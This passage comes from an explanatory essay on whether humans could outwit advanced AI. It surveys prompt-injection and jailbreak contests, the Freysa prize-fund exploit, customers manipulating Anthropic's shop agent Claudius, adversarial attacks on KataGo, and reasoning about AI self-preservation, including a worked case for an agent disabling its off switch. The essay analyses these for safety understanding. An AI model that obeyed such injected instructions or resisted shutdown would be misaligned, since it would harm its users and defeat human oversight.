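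But the drugs and control prompts changed as well. The pilot used lidocaine, which dentists inject every day, while the main study used more tightly regulated substances. In the pilot's authority control, the user cited somebody with no knowledge of AI, which might have counted against the request. To separate these explanations, someone would have to run the old prompts on the new models, or the new prompts on the old one.

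Lennart Meincke, who led the work, thinks newer models are harder to sway, but he told Knowledge at Wharton that he would be surprised if the problem ever went away completely. The main study is good evidence that a reasoning step doesn't fix the problem and that it isn't limited to one company's models. It is weaker evidence about the strongest models, because all three it tested were small, cheap versions in their model families.

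### The shop that gave things away

Some of the best evidence for the cunning argument comes from a small shop that Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran in Anthropic's San Francisco office in early 2025. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, set up the experiment with the testing firm Andon Labs. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by chat.

Employees immediately tried to make it misbehave. Claudius refused to order sensitive items or explain how to make harmful substances, but it was hopeless at haggling. Customers talked it into discount codes, others used those codes to bargain down their own prices, and it gave some things away, including a tungsten cube. One employee asked why it offered a 25% staff discount when 99% of its customers were staff. Claudius called this an excellent point, announced that it would drop discount codes, and was offering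 them again within days. (It also failed to take up an offer of $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15, so not all of its problems came from trickery.)

*Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, in which Anthropic switched to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. The company added better tools, such as a display of what each item had cost, and appointed a second agent as Claudius's chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80%, giveaways fell by half, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared.

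The customers then tried other tricks. During a vote on what to name the chief executive, an employee claimed without evidence that a whole part of the company had backed one suggestion. The employee then proposed adding a colleague's name to it, and Claudius announced the colleague as the actual chief executive. Another employee got both agents to agree to buy onions in January at a price set in advance, a kind of contract that the United States banned in 1958. The agents cancelled it only when somebody told them about the law. Anthropic later lent the shop to Wall Street Journal reporters, who found other ways to get free goods.

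People repeatedly outwitted a fairly capable system by talking to it. They had months to practise and little to lose if a trick failed, and Anthropic hadn't added any special defences against them.

### Freysa's prize fund

Freysa, launched in November 2024, was a game played for real money. Players paid to send messages to an AI agent that controlled a prize fund and was instructed never to pay it out. The fees went into the fund, and each message cost more than the last. According to The Block's *'Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans'*, 195 players had made 482 attempts by the time one of them won $47,316.

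The winner tricked Freysa into treating its payment function as necessary for accepting money as well as for paying out the prize, rather than arguing that it should break its rule. The winner then offered a donation. Freysa used the function to accept it, which sent the whole fund to the winner.

The programmer Simon Willison is sceptical of such contests when the instructions are secret. But he points out in *0xfreysa/agent* that anyone could inspect Freysa's instructions and source code, so players knew exactly what they had to overcome. The rising price of messages also discouraged guessing. With one success in 482 attempts, an average message had an expected value of about $98 by the end. The last one cost about $449, so it was worth sending only for someone with a better idea than everyone else.

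### Contests in attacking agents

Freysa was a single agent with one rule, but public contests have since tested many agents at once, which gives a better idea of how often attacks work. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3.4%, and every model failed repeatedly on every kind of forbidden behaviour in the contest. When the organisers tried a selection of the attacks again, models broke the rules on 20% to 60% of the behaviours after a single attempt, and most models did so on close to 100% after ten.

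The security company Gray Swan ran a stricter contest, only for indirect prompt injections. An attack counted only if it made the agent do something harmful and left no sign of it in the agent's reply to its user. In one scenario, the attacker's text is in a marketing email and has to make the agent mark a message about an urgent deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 8,648 successes in about 272,000 attempts by 464 people. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

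Those rates probably overstate the danger of a single attack in real life, because contestants could read the agent's whole conversation before writing their text and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. But a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results, so the average attempt understates what a good attacker can do. One template, with small changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

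More capable models weren't reliably harder to trick. Dziemian and colleagues compared how often attacks on each model succeeded with the model's score on a difficult science exam, and found a weak link that could easily be chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85%, but attacks on Gemini worked nearly twice as often. Within the Claude family, the more capable models did resist better. How a company trains its models seems to matter more than how capable they are. This lends some support to the weak-spot argument, because it suggests that these weaknesses won't disappear as models improve unless someone works on them.

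### How often the newest models resist

Companies have worked on defending their models against prompt injection. In September 2026 Anthropic published results for Claude Fable 5.1 on 1,804 attacks that Gray Swan had selected from its contests because they worked on many models. Attackers succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% of the time with 15. At 15 attempts, the best rival model let through 9.2%, and most let through between 24% and 53%. Later that month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 showed that the model matched or beat its predecessor, Opus 5, on every injection test it reported.

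According to OpenAI's October figures, GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones, so nearly three in every hundred hidden instructions got through (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). The two companies used different tests, so these numbers are not a fair way to rank their models.

A fixed set of old attacks is also a fairly easy test, so Anthropic added an automated attacker, which Gray Swan had trained on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models. Given 200 attempts at each scenario, the attacker succeeded against Fable 5.1 at least once in 31 of the 40. With an extra check for injected instructions switched on, it still succeeded in 18. Against Sonnet 5, a less capable model, it succeeded in only seven scenarios, or five with the check.

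Jailbreaks have become expensive on some models but remain cheap on others. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI estimated the cost of making four leading models reliably help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted jailbreaking, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300.

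People are also still trying to trick AI systems. Gray Swan relaunched its red teaming contest in October with $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

### The advantage of trying again

A low success rate doesn't protect a system much if the attacker can keep trying. Suppose each try has a chance p of working, and the result of one try doesn't affect the others. The chance that all n tries fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At 1% per try, an attacker has an even chance of succeeding after 69 tries and about a 99% chance after 500. If the developer cuts the rate to 0.1%, the chance after 500 tries falls to 39%, but it climbs back to 99% after about 4,600 tries, which an attacker can automate with software.

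Real attempts aren't independent, which helps the defender. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives that model's failure rate against strong attacks as 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after a hundred. If attempts were independent, the rate would be similar after ten, at 38%, but would reach 99% after a hundred. This is probably because some targets are much harder than others, so later attempts are mostly against targets that rarely break.

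The success rate of attacks on the same model can vary widely depending on how it is used. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed in all 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its screen, 17.8% of attacks worked on the first attempt and 78.6% had worked by the 200th.

Detection changes the attacker's odds even more. Suppose again that each try works 1% of the time, but that each failure has a 5% chance of alerting somebody who locks the attacker out. Even with unlimited tries, the attacker's chance of succeeding is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05), or about 17%. Contestants and Claudius's customers didn't risk being locked out this way. People trying to outwit an advanced system might, and the system could respond with something worse than a lockout.

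The retry advantage doesn't belong to humans in particular, either. An AI that can write to a million people has it too.

### Habits learned from human text

Whether any of these tricks would work on an advanced system depends on why they work now. Meincke and colleagues don't know exactly why persuasion works, but they think the most plausible explanation is that the effects come mainly from the training text. In that text, people defer to experts, return favours and go easier on their relatives. A model that learns to predict it learns how people usually respond to an expert's request, and may respond the same way when a user claims to be an expert.

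If they are right, better training could weaken the habit without removing the knowledge behind it. An advanced system would need to know how flattery affects people in order to understand them, but it wouldn't have to respond to flattery itself. Memory would help only a little, by letting the system recognise a familiar approach. An outside check could help more. A second system that saw only the request for a steroid recipe, and not the touching story about who wanted it, couldn't be swayed by the story. The drawback is that who wants something is sometimes a good reason to provide it, as when a pharmacist gives a patient a prescribed drug.

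### Training to be helpful

Anthropic suspects that training Claude to be helpful caused many of Claudius's problems by leading the agents to make business decisions the way a friend who just wants to be nice would.

Training could make a model less obliging, but customers don't want an assistant that treats them with suspicion. It's also hard to make a model comply with fewer harmful requests without making it comply with fewer legitimate ones. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 as an agent, it helped with legitimate security work more often than any other model in the comparison, but it also refused malicious requests least often.

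In the shop, a simple procedure curbed Claudius's generosity better than supervision by another AI agent. The chief executive agent was supposed to stop Claudius giving money away, but it approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused. It ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and was about as accommodating. Anthropic also told Claudius to look up prices and delivery times before quoting them, which made its offers less generous and more realistic. Memory alone did little. In the first phase, Claudius could keep notes but still went back to giving discounts.

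Exploiting an AI's eagerness to help is a poor strategy against the kind of system that worries Soares and Yudkowsky. People built that eagerness into AI systems, and an advanced system whose goals conflicted with people's might lack it or only pretend to have it. The strategy would then work best on the systems people least need to outwit.

### Instructions and data in one stream

Injections work because a language model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the contents of a stranger's email as one long sequence of tokens. Markers show which part is which, and the model has learned to give some parts more weight than others, but nothing forces it to do so. In Gray Swan's contest, the most successful kind of attack imitated the model's own reasoning. Dziemian and colleagues report that it worked 4.3% of the time. Threats and promises of reward worked almost as often.

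Training has reduced this problem a lot. In one of Anthropic's injection tests, the attack success rate without extra safeguards was 31.5% against Claude Opus 4.8 and 3.7% against Opus 5. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes how OpenAI now trains an attacker model by self-play to find weaknesses before a release.

However, Zorz (2026) reports in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that agents became easier to hijack after training on a larger number of attacks. A large collection can consist mostly of one attack repeated, so developers need variety more than quantity.

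Outside checks address the cause more directly. Dziemian and colleagues recommend designs that keep untrusted text away from the part of the system that decides what to do. For instance, an agent might read a stranger's email with a component that cannot send anything. Anthropic uses one check on the agent's input and another on what the agent is about to do, so an attacker has to get past both.

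Memory would not solve this problem, because a false instruction can be unlike anything the system has seen before. People have a mild form of the same weakness, since they hear real and fake orders through the same ears, and a caller posing as their bank exploits this. But few people would empty their account because a leaflet told them to. An advanced system ought to be able to resist at least that kind of trick, even if a good enough forgery could still fool it.

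### Seeing only the conversation

Today's AI agents can judge whether a story is plausible, but they often can't find out whether it's true. Claudius couldn't go and ask whether anyone had really voted, and Freysa took a player's word for what one of its own functions did. People usually catch lies later, through evidence or other people, and these agents often have access to neither.

Checking claims against outside sources would remove most of this weakness, and it doesn't require great intelligence. An agent with access to the ballot could have counted the votes. Training helps if it teaches a system to look things up before acting, and memory helps if it lets the system compare today's story with last week's. An advanced system with cameras, company records and the ability to phone people could check far more claims than any human has time for. It could still be wrong about anything it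 couldn't check, so a lot depends on how much access people give it.

### Forgetting each attempt

Talking to a language model doesn't change the numbers inside it. Unless the developer adds some kind of memory, every conversation starts from the same point, so an attacker's 500th attempt is against exactly the same model as the first. This is why retrying helps attackers so much, and memory is the obvious remedy. A system with a record of 499 failed attempts would presumably treat the next message from the same person with suspicion.

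An AI agent that remembers old tricks can still miss a new one. SourcePulse's *agent by 0xfreysa* describes Freysa as learning from earlier play, but Freysa still lost. In *Agents of Chaos*, a set of eleven case studies, researchers tested agents with impersonation, social engineering and injections through the agents' own memory. Some of the agents obeyed people who weren't their owners. Memory gives attackers another place to leave instructions, which may remain after the conversation ends.

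A trick that becomes well known may not work for long, because the developer can block it even if the model doesn't remember it. In 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw its Fable and Mythos models over a jailbreak that could get them to reveal security flaws in software. Fable 5 returned in July with a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026).

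Today's attackers can practise on one copy of a model and then use what works on another. This would be riskier for someone hoping to beat an advanced system with a single well-timed trick, because if the system's copies shared what they learned, each rehearsal could alert all of them. Practising on a weaker model would be safer but might not help. When Dziemian and colleagues took attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the easier models to beat in their contest, and tried them on Claude Opus 4.5, none of them worked.

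## Can a weaker human player beat a stronger machine?

Games are a good test of whether cunning can beat superior ability, because players' results show who is stronger. In Go, a board game about surrounding territory, a program that loses to amateurs has beaten one of the world's strongest programs almost every time. A person then learned the trick and used it to win without a computer's help. This is strong evidence for the weak-spot argument but weaker evidence for the cunning argument, because a machine found the trick.

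### How a bad player beat KataGo

KataGo, a free Go program that learned by playing against itself, is far stronger than any human. Before each move, it searches through possible continuations, using a neural network to suggest promising moves and estimate the chance of winning. Researchers measure this search in visits, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. This attacker played against a copy of KataGo that didn't learn from the games. When the attacker looked ahead, it ran KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It had no access to the numbers inside the network, but it could run the network on any position, as often as needed. It started by playing at random against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to a stronger version whenever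 it was winning often enough.

The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules that computers use. The attacker won 99.9% of games against a KataGo that didn't search. The researchers then added a rule against passing too early, and the attacker lost all of the next 1,000 games.

The researchers repeated the training against the repaired KataGo, and the new attacker found what they call the cyclic trick. In Go, you capture a group of connected stones by filling every empty point next to it. The attacker places a group where KataGo will surround it with a ring of stones, then surrounds the ring from the outside and captures the whole ring. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring.

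KataGo lost 97.3% of 1,000 games to the attacker when using 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which it is much stronger than the best humans. It still lost 72% of 50 games with ten million visits, which take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

The attacker is bad at Go in general. Amateurs beat it, it beats KataGo, and KataGo beats the amateurs, as in rock-paper-scissors. Rating systems give each player a single number, and the player with the higher number should usually win, so no set of ratings can fit all three results.

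### Winning without a computer

Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, learned the trick by studying the attacker's games. He then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, with no help from a program. He won even after giving the bot nine free stones, a head start that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. PC Gamer's *A human has beat an AI* quotes him as saying that a human would have found the manoeuvre "easy to spot".

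People also adapted the trick better than the program that discovered it. Wang's attacker, which had trained only against KataGo, won 6.1% of its games against the Go program Leela Zero and 3.5% against another, ELF OpenGo. Human players have used the trick to beat both, along with several other top programs. This is some evidence for the cunning argument, but many enthusiasts and professionals had practised with KataGo since 2019 and, as far as Wang and colleagues know, none had found the weakness.

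The Go champion Lee Sedol found a trick unaided in 2016, when he lost to DeepMind's program AlphaGo by four games to one. He won the fourth game with a move meant to make the computer miscalculate, which he wouldn't have played against a human. Blue Roof Politics' *Lee Se-dol, Go Champion, Looks Back on Defeating AI* reports from his memoir that he felt he had cheated. He played the fifth game without tricks and lost.

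### Repairs that didn't last

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its practice games from positions where the trick was already under way. By May 2023, a new version using only 32 visits per move beat the original attacker in all 50 games. After more training against the repaired versions, the attacker won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, using a slightly different form of the trick.

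In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested three defences. The first was training on hand-picked positions, which KataGo's developers had continued. The second was nine rounds of training in which KataGo learned to beat the latest attacker and the attacker then learned to beat the new KataGo. The third was a Go program they built around a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case the weakness came from KataGo's design.

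| Defence | Attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked positions, December 2023 version | New "gift" trick | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-picked positions, December 2023 version | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-picked positions, May 2024 version | Cyclic, with a bigger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | Cyclic, by the last attacker in the race | 65,536 | 42% |
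| Nine-round arms race | Cyclic, by a newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift trick, KataGo gives up two stones for no good reason and then can't recapture a stone, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. The other attacks are all versions of the ring, and humans find them about equally easy to defend against, according to Tseng and colleagues. KataGo learned to handle the versions it had trained against but still failed against new ones, so it apparently never learned the general idea that a ring can be in danger.

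The defences did make attacks harder. The newly trained attacker in the table won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. *Adversarial policies in Go*, a website of example games, includes one in which Pelrine beats the December 2023 version by hand, but KataGo was using only one visit per move. According to the site, the attack is difficult for people to learn and needs more precision as KataGo searches more. So repairs can make a trick too difficult for most people while programs can still use it.

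Defending against any attack that stays the same also takes relatively little computing. In the arms race, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues think a program trained on enough different attacks might become fully resistant, though theirs didn't.

### KataGo in 2026

KataGo is still improving. According to Lantz's interview in *Go Lives*, members of one online group look for positions that KataGo misreads so that they can train it on those positions. The newest version that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024. There doesn't seem to be a published attack of this kind on a version from 2025 or 2026, so it is unclear whether the cyclic trick still works.

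In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo by two games to one in Seoul. The main qualification is that he began each game with two extra stones, which the headline of PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* omits. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) explains that humans can no longer compete with the best programs on even terms. Shin also had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and couldn't think during Shin's turns, according to the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026).

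The two stones were worth about 17 points. Shin won the second game by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5, so KataGo recovered part of that advantage in both. Few people had expected him to win more than one game. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Can't stop AI in Go* quotes Lee Sedol as saying that even with the same head start, he still lost to AI.

Shin won without trickery. In the second game he chose a long, well-studied opening that used up much of the board and left KataGo less room to catch up. In the third he avoided fights and protected his lead, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). The match is evidence that a weaker player can hold on to a large enough head start, which is different from outwitting the opponent.

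### Average strength and worst-case strength

KataGo is very strong on average against the opponents it usually meets, but its worst-case strength, meaning how well it does against the opponent best at beating it, can be terrible. Self-play can leave this weakness uncorrected because a program only learns from mistakes that its opponent punishes, and a copy of KataGo misjudges rings in the same way. This is so even though self-play is supposed to improve both average and worst-case strength by making a player face its own weaknesses until it fixes them.

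Game theorists measure worst-case strength by exploitability, which is how much an ideal opponent gains against a fixed strategy, compared with what it would get against perfect play. For a strategy s in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss:

exploitability(s) = maxᵣ u(r, s) − v

Here u(r, s) is what the opponent wins on average by playing strategy r against s, maxᵣ means that the opponent picks the best r, and v is what the opponent would win if both sides played perfectly. Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, so nobody can calculate KataGo's exploitability exactly. An attacker's results only give a lower bound on it.

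The calculation is easy for matching pennies. Two players each show one side of a coin at the same moment. The first player wins the stake if the sides match, and the second wins it if they differ. With perfect play, both players average zero, so v is 0.

Suppose the second player shows heads 60% of the time. The first player does best by always showing heads, which wins 60% of rounds and loses 40%. That gains 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 of the stake per round, so the second player's exploitability is 0.2. If a player shows heads with probability p, independently each round, their exploitability is |2p − 1|. At p = 0.5, the same odds as a fair coin, it is zero, and no opponent, not even an advanced AI system, can do better than break even on average.

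The 50/50 player is safe from exploitation but only breaks even, even against a fool. To exploit someone who favours heads, you have to stop playing 50/50, which makes you predictable too. The player who shows heads every time beats the 60% player but loses every round to anyone who catches on. Similarly, Wang's attacker is so specialised in beating KataGo that an ordinary amateur can beat it.

### People are bad at being random

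A player who shows heads half the time can still be exploited. One who alternates heads and tails, for example, loses every round once the opponent spots the pattern. People rarely alternate that strictly, but they have subtler habits.

In the early 1950s David Hagelbarger, an engineer at Bell Labs, built a machine that looked for these habits while playing matching pennies against people. It won 5,218 of 9,795 rounds, or 53.3%, which is far too many to be luck. His colleague Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, built a simpler "mind-reading machine" in 1953. Shannon's machine tracked whether the player had won or lost each of the last two rounds and whether they had switched sides between them, eight possible situations in all. For each situation, it recorded whether the player switched or repeated their choice after the last two times it came up. If the player had done the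 same thing both times, the machine predicted they would do it again. Otherwise it chose at random.

A player who knew the design could beat the machine by doing the same thing twice in each situation and then changing. The machine would guess wrong after every such pair and guess at random the rest of the time, so the player would win three rounds in four. But they would have to keep track of all eight situations in their head. Like Wang's attacker, they would be exploiting a fixed opponent whose workings they knew.

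When people make up a series of coin tosses, they usually switch between heads and tails too often. A hundred tosses of a fair coin have about an 80% chance of including six heads or six tails in a row, but an invented series often has no run that long. Practice helps only partly. In 2001 the economists Mark Walker and John Wooders studied serves in major tennis matches, where the server wants to be hard to predict. The players divided their serves between left and right about as theory recommends, but they still switched sides too often.

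Evolution doesn't seem to have given humans a special talent for being unpredictable. In 2014 Christopher Martin, Colin Camerer and colleagues had chimpanzees and people play versions of matching pennies, and the chimpanzees came closer to the theoretically best strategy. But humans can use tools to help. Some poker players decide whether to bluff by glancing at the second hand of a watch, which removes the habit an opponent would exploit, though they still have to work out how often to bluff.

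### Bluffing without cunning

Poker programs learned to bluff from arithmetic, even though poker looks like a better test of cunning than Go because players hide their cards and bluff. Suppose there is $100 in the pot and you bet another $100 on the last round, with either an unbeatable hand or a worthless one. Your opponent must pay $100 to call, and wins $200 if you were bluffing. If a third of your bets are bluffs, calling wins $200 a third of the time and loses $100 the rest of the time, which averages zero. Folding also gains nothing from that point, so your opponent can't profit from either choice. They should always fold if you bluff less often than that, and always call if you bluff more often.

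A full game needs millions of such balances at once. Programs find them with a method called counterfactual regret minimisation. The program plays against itself and, after each hand, works out how much better every other choice would have done. This difference is called "regret", and the program then makes the choices with the most regret more often. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, its average strategy approaches perfect play without the program having to read a face or imagine what the other player is thinking.

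In 2015 Michael Bowling and colleagues at the University of Alberta used a version of this method to practically solve a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes. Against their program, Cepheus, a perfect opponent would win an average of less than a thousandth of the big blind, a compulsory bet at the start of each hand. If the big blind is $10, that's less than one cent a hand. Someone who folded every hand would lose an average of $7.50.

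No-limit poker is much harder to solve because players can bet any amount they have. In 2017 Viliam Lisý and Bowling tested leading no-limit programs with a simple method for exploiting them. The method won about four times as much per hand as it would have from someone who always folded. The programs had done well in competitions against one another, but like KataGo, they played very badly against an opponent that targeted their weaknesses.

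Libratus, another no-limit program, beat four top professionals over 120,000 hands that same year. The professionals compared notes each evening and looked for weaknesses to exploit the next day. But overnight, Libratus calculated better responses to the bet sizes they had been using, so the weaknesses they found tended to disappear. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Libratus also made "overbets", bets bigger than the pot, in ways that weren't then part of top-level play. Its successor, Pluribus, beat professionals at six-player tables, where the mathematical guarantee no longer holds.

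A more recent program beat the two strongest human players of Generals.io, by 189 games to 67 and by 32 to 18. In this game, two players move armies across a mostly hidden map. They can set ambushes, or fake an attack on one side while sending the real one round the other. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) describe the program in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a small network for seven days on four graphics chips, using no human games and rewarding it only for winning.

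These programs are a serious problem for the cunning argument, because they had no ancestors who survived by deception, and most weren't trained on text about it. At least some kinds of bluffing come from practice against a good opponent. A defender of the argument can still say that poker bluffs are much simpler than lies, because a bluffer only has to choose a bet, while a liar has to invent a story that fits everything the listener knows.

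### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Yudkowsky, who expects people to lose to a superintelligence, has a more general argument for doubting that you can outwit a better player. If you could always predict where a much stronger chess player would move, you could make the same moves and be just as strong. So you can't always predict the moves, even though you can predict that the stronger player will win. Yudkowsky calls this combination Vingean uncertainty, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who wrote about the difficulty of imagining characters cleverer than their author.

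AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol broke a rule that Go players learn as children, and some viewers thought the operator had made a mistake. AlphaGo won the game.

A grandmaster's moves surprise you because they are better than the ones you would have thought of, not because they are random. If you gave a probability to each move you thought the grandmaster might make, a machine that picked moves at random using those probabilities would be as hard for you to predict as the grandmaster but much easier to beat.

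If Yudkowsky is right, people can't outwit an advanced system by predicting its choices, at least in the areas where it is better than they are. They might identify its goal and still not see how it will achieve it.

KataGo is an exception to both halves of Yudkowsky's argument. Almost anyone would have expected it to beat a program that loses to amateurs, but it lost. The weaker program also predicted KataGo's moves without being as good at Go, because it could run KataGo's network.

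Yudkowsky's side can reply that KataGo couldn't reflect on its own weaknesses, whereas an advanced system could find and fix its weaknesses before anyone else discovered them. That is plausible, and Libratus did something similar on a small scale. But the nine-round arms race was also an attempt to find and fix weaknesses. It used far more computing than a human attacker would need to exploit one, and it still left a weakness that humans find obvious.

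The strongest human in Straka and colleagues' test won about 26% of games against the program. If each game is independent, that player would have a 17% chance of winning a best-of-three match and an 8% chance of winning a best-of-seven. A weaker side therefore has its best chance in one short contest that depends heavily on luck. This fits the hope of beating a powerful AI with a single trick, but the trick would still be very likely to fail.

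### How far the Go result carries

The attack on KataGo depended on access that people may not have to an advanced system. Wang's team could run an unchanging copy of their opponent as often as they liked. The company that builds an AI has this access to its own model, so it could search the model for weaknesses before relying on it. Finding weaknesses would be much harder for an outsider, or for anyone facing a system that keeps learning. Tseng and colleagues suggest defending Go programs by updating them while an attacker is still practising, and an advanced system might update itself this way.

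The attacker also lost a great many games before it found the trick, and KataGo never adapted to its attempts. Like repeated attacks on language models, this approach works only if failures have no consequences.

Go also has known rules, and a computer can play out a whole game in moments and check who won. Nobody can do that with a bank fraud or an attempt to shut down a data centre. A person planning to trick an advanced system would have to guess what it knows, what it can do and what would count as success.

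The complexity of the real world could help either side. Tseng and colleagues argue that if developers can't remove such weaknesses in a small, well-defined game, they will probably find it even harder elsewhere. Advanced systems may then have blind spots as strange as KataGo's, and some may be simple enough for a person to exploit. But people have blind spots too, and nobody can quickly retrain them. KataGo doesn't look for its human opponents' particular habits, but an advanced system might if it could model individual people well enough.

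People would have a head start because they own the buildings, electricity supply and computers that an AI runs on. Shin's match suggests that a careful player can protect such a lead by keeping the game simple and avoiding fights. But unlike KataGo, which couldn't talk to Shin, an advanced AI could try to persuade people to give up their advantages.

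## Would an AI have a survival drive that people could exploit?

People can switch an AI off, which gives them a big advantage over it. If an AI wanted to stay on, people might be able to control it with threats and promises, as they often control each other, but it would also have a motive to resist them. Models have resisted shutdown in several experiments, though often just to finish a task. Threats so far look like a poor way to control them.

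### Instinct or calculation

In their Scientific American article, Zador and LeCun compare intelligence to horns, which help an animal win fights but don't make it want to fight. Female Asian elephants are very intelligent and live in close groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males often fight over mates. Zador and LeCun conclude that the urge to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. They think that an AI's intelligence is not tied to survival because AI never evolved, and they expect even robot armies to stay under human command.

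Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, agrees that machines have no inborn wish to survive but thinks they could work out that they need to. In *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (Scientific American, 2016), he imagines a robot whose only purpose is to fetch coffee. It can't do that if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to disable its off switch, or even to kill anyone who might interfere.

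For this robot, staying on is an instrumental goal, something an agent pursues because it helps with almost any other goal. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made a similar argument in 2008. In 2012 Bostrom argued more generally that some intermediate aims improve an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. If they are right, an AI could resist shutdown without a survival instinct.

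### What the off switch costs an agent

Suppose an agent scores 1 point for finishing a task and nothing otherwise, and there is a 30% chance that someone will switch it off first. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected score is 0.7. If it can disable the switch for a 0.05-point deduction, its expected score is 0.95. Disabling the switch therefore raises its expected score by 0.25, even though staying on earns no points in itself.

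That changes if the agent's goals give weight to letting people stop it. If it loses w points for interfering with the switch, it does better to leave the switch alone whenever w is more than 0.25. But the weight needed varies with the situation. If the chance of a shutdown were 90%, w would have to be more than 0.85. Developers also can't set w directly in a language model, so they can only train the model to behave as if it had such a weight.

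Russell's solution is to build a machine that tries to satisfy human values but is never certain what they are. It would then treat someone reaching for the off switch as evidence that it is about to do harm. Suppose people press the switch only when finishing the task would be worth −2 points to them. An agent that cares about their points still expects 0.7 if it leaves the switch alone, because people shut it down in every harmful case. If it disables the switch, it expects only 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−2) − 0.05 = 0.05.

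This works only while the agent respects people's judgement. Suppose it thinks that people sometimes press the switch by mistake, when finishing would have been worth 1 point. If we ignore the small penalty for disabling the switch, the agent should accept a shutdown only if it thinks people are right more than a third of the time. A very capable system might think they are right less often than that.

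In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that Bostrom's thesis needs much stronger assumptions to support fears of catastrophe. An agent may have many goals, including respect for what people want, and staying switched on could conflict with some of them. Thorstad's dog, for example, would rather eat something he has found on a walk, but drops it when asked. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell makes a similar objection in Quanta Magazine, pointing out that a person asked for a cup of coffee doesn't start accumulating all the world's resources to make sure nobody stops them.

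These objections show that an incentive to stay on needn't determine what an agent does, but they leave open whether training will give an agent the right other goals and whether its developers could tell if it didn't.

### Does competition select for self-preservation?

Hendrycks expects self-preserving AI for a different reason. He argues that AI development already meets the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, because models vary, each generation inherits much from the last, and the successful ones survive in the market. As people hand more decisions to AI, he expects companies and governments to adopt whichever agents compete best, and those agents to be deceptive and power-seeking.

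Boudry compares AI development to dog breeding. He accepts that AI meets the three conditions but points out that dogs do too. In his view, only blind selection tends to produce selfishness. Fierce competition between companies also needn't make their products aggressive. Airlines, for example, compete hard, and flying has become much safer because passengers want safety. Even a hostile army wouldn't want a weapon that attacks its makers.

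Boudry's examples suggest some limits to this reassurance. Cattle still kick and struggle after thousands of years of breeding, although their wild ancestors had a survival instinct and AI may not start with one. Boudry also quotes Darwin as saying that breeders can select only for "external and visible characters". A model that resisted shutdown only when nobody was watching could pass that kind of selection. Customers also want agents that finish long jobs despite obstacles, which can include being switched off.

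Boudry agrees with Hendrycks that AIs could become dangerous if people let them compete freely, with the most ruthless surviving. Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI’s Future* adds that an AI may not need its own desire to dominate, because the people it works with can supply one.

### Palisade's shutdown test

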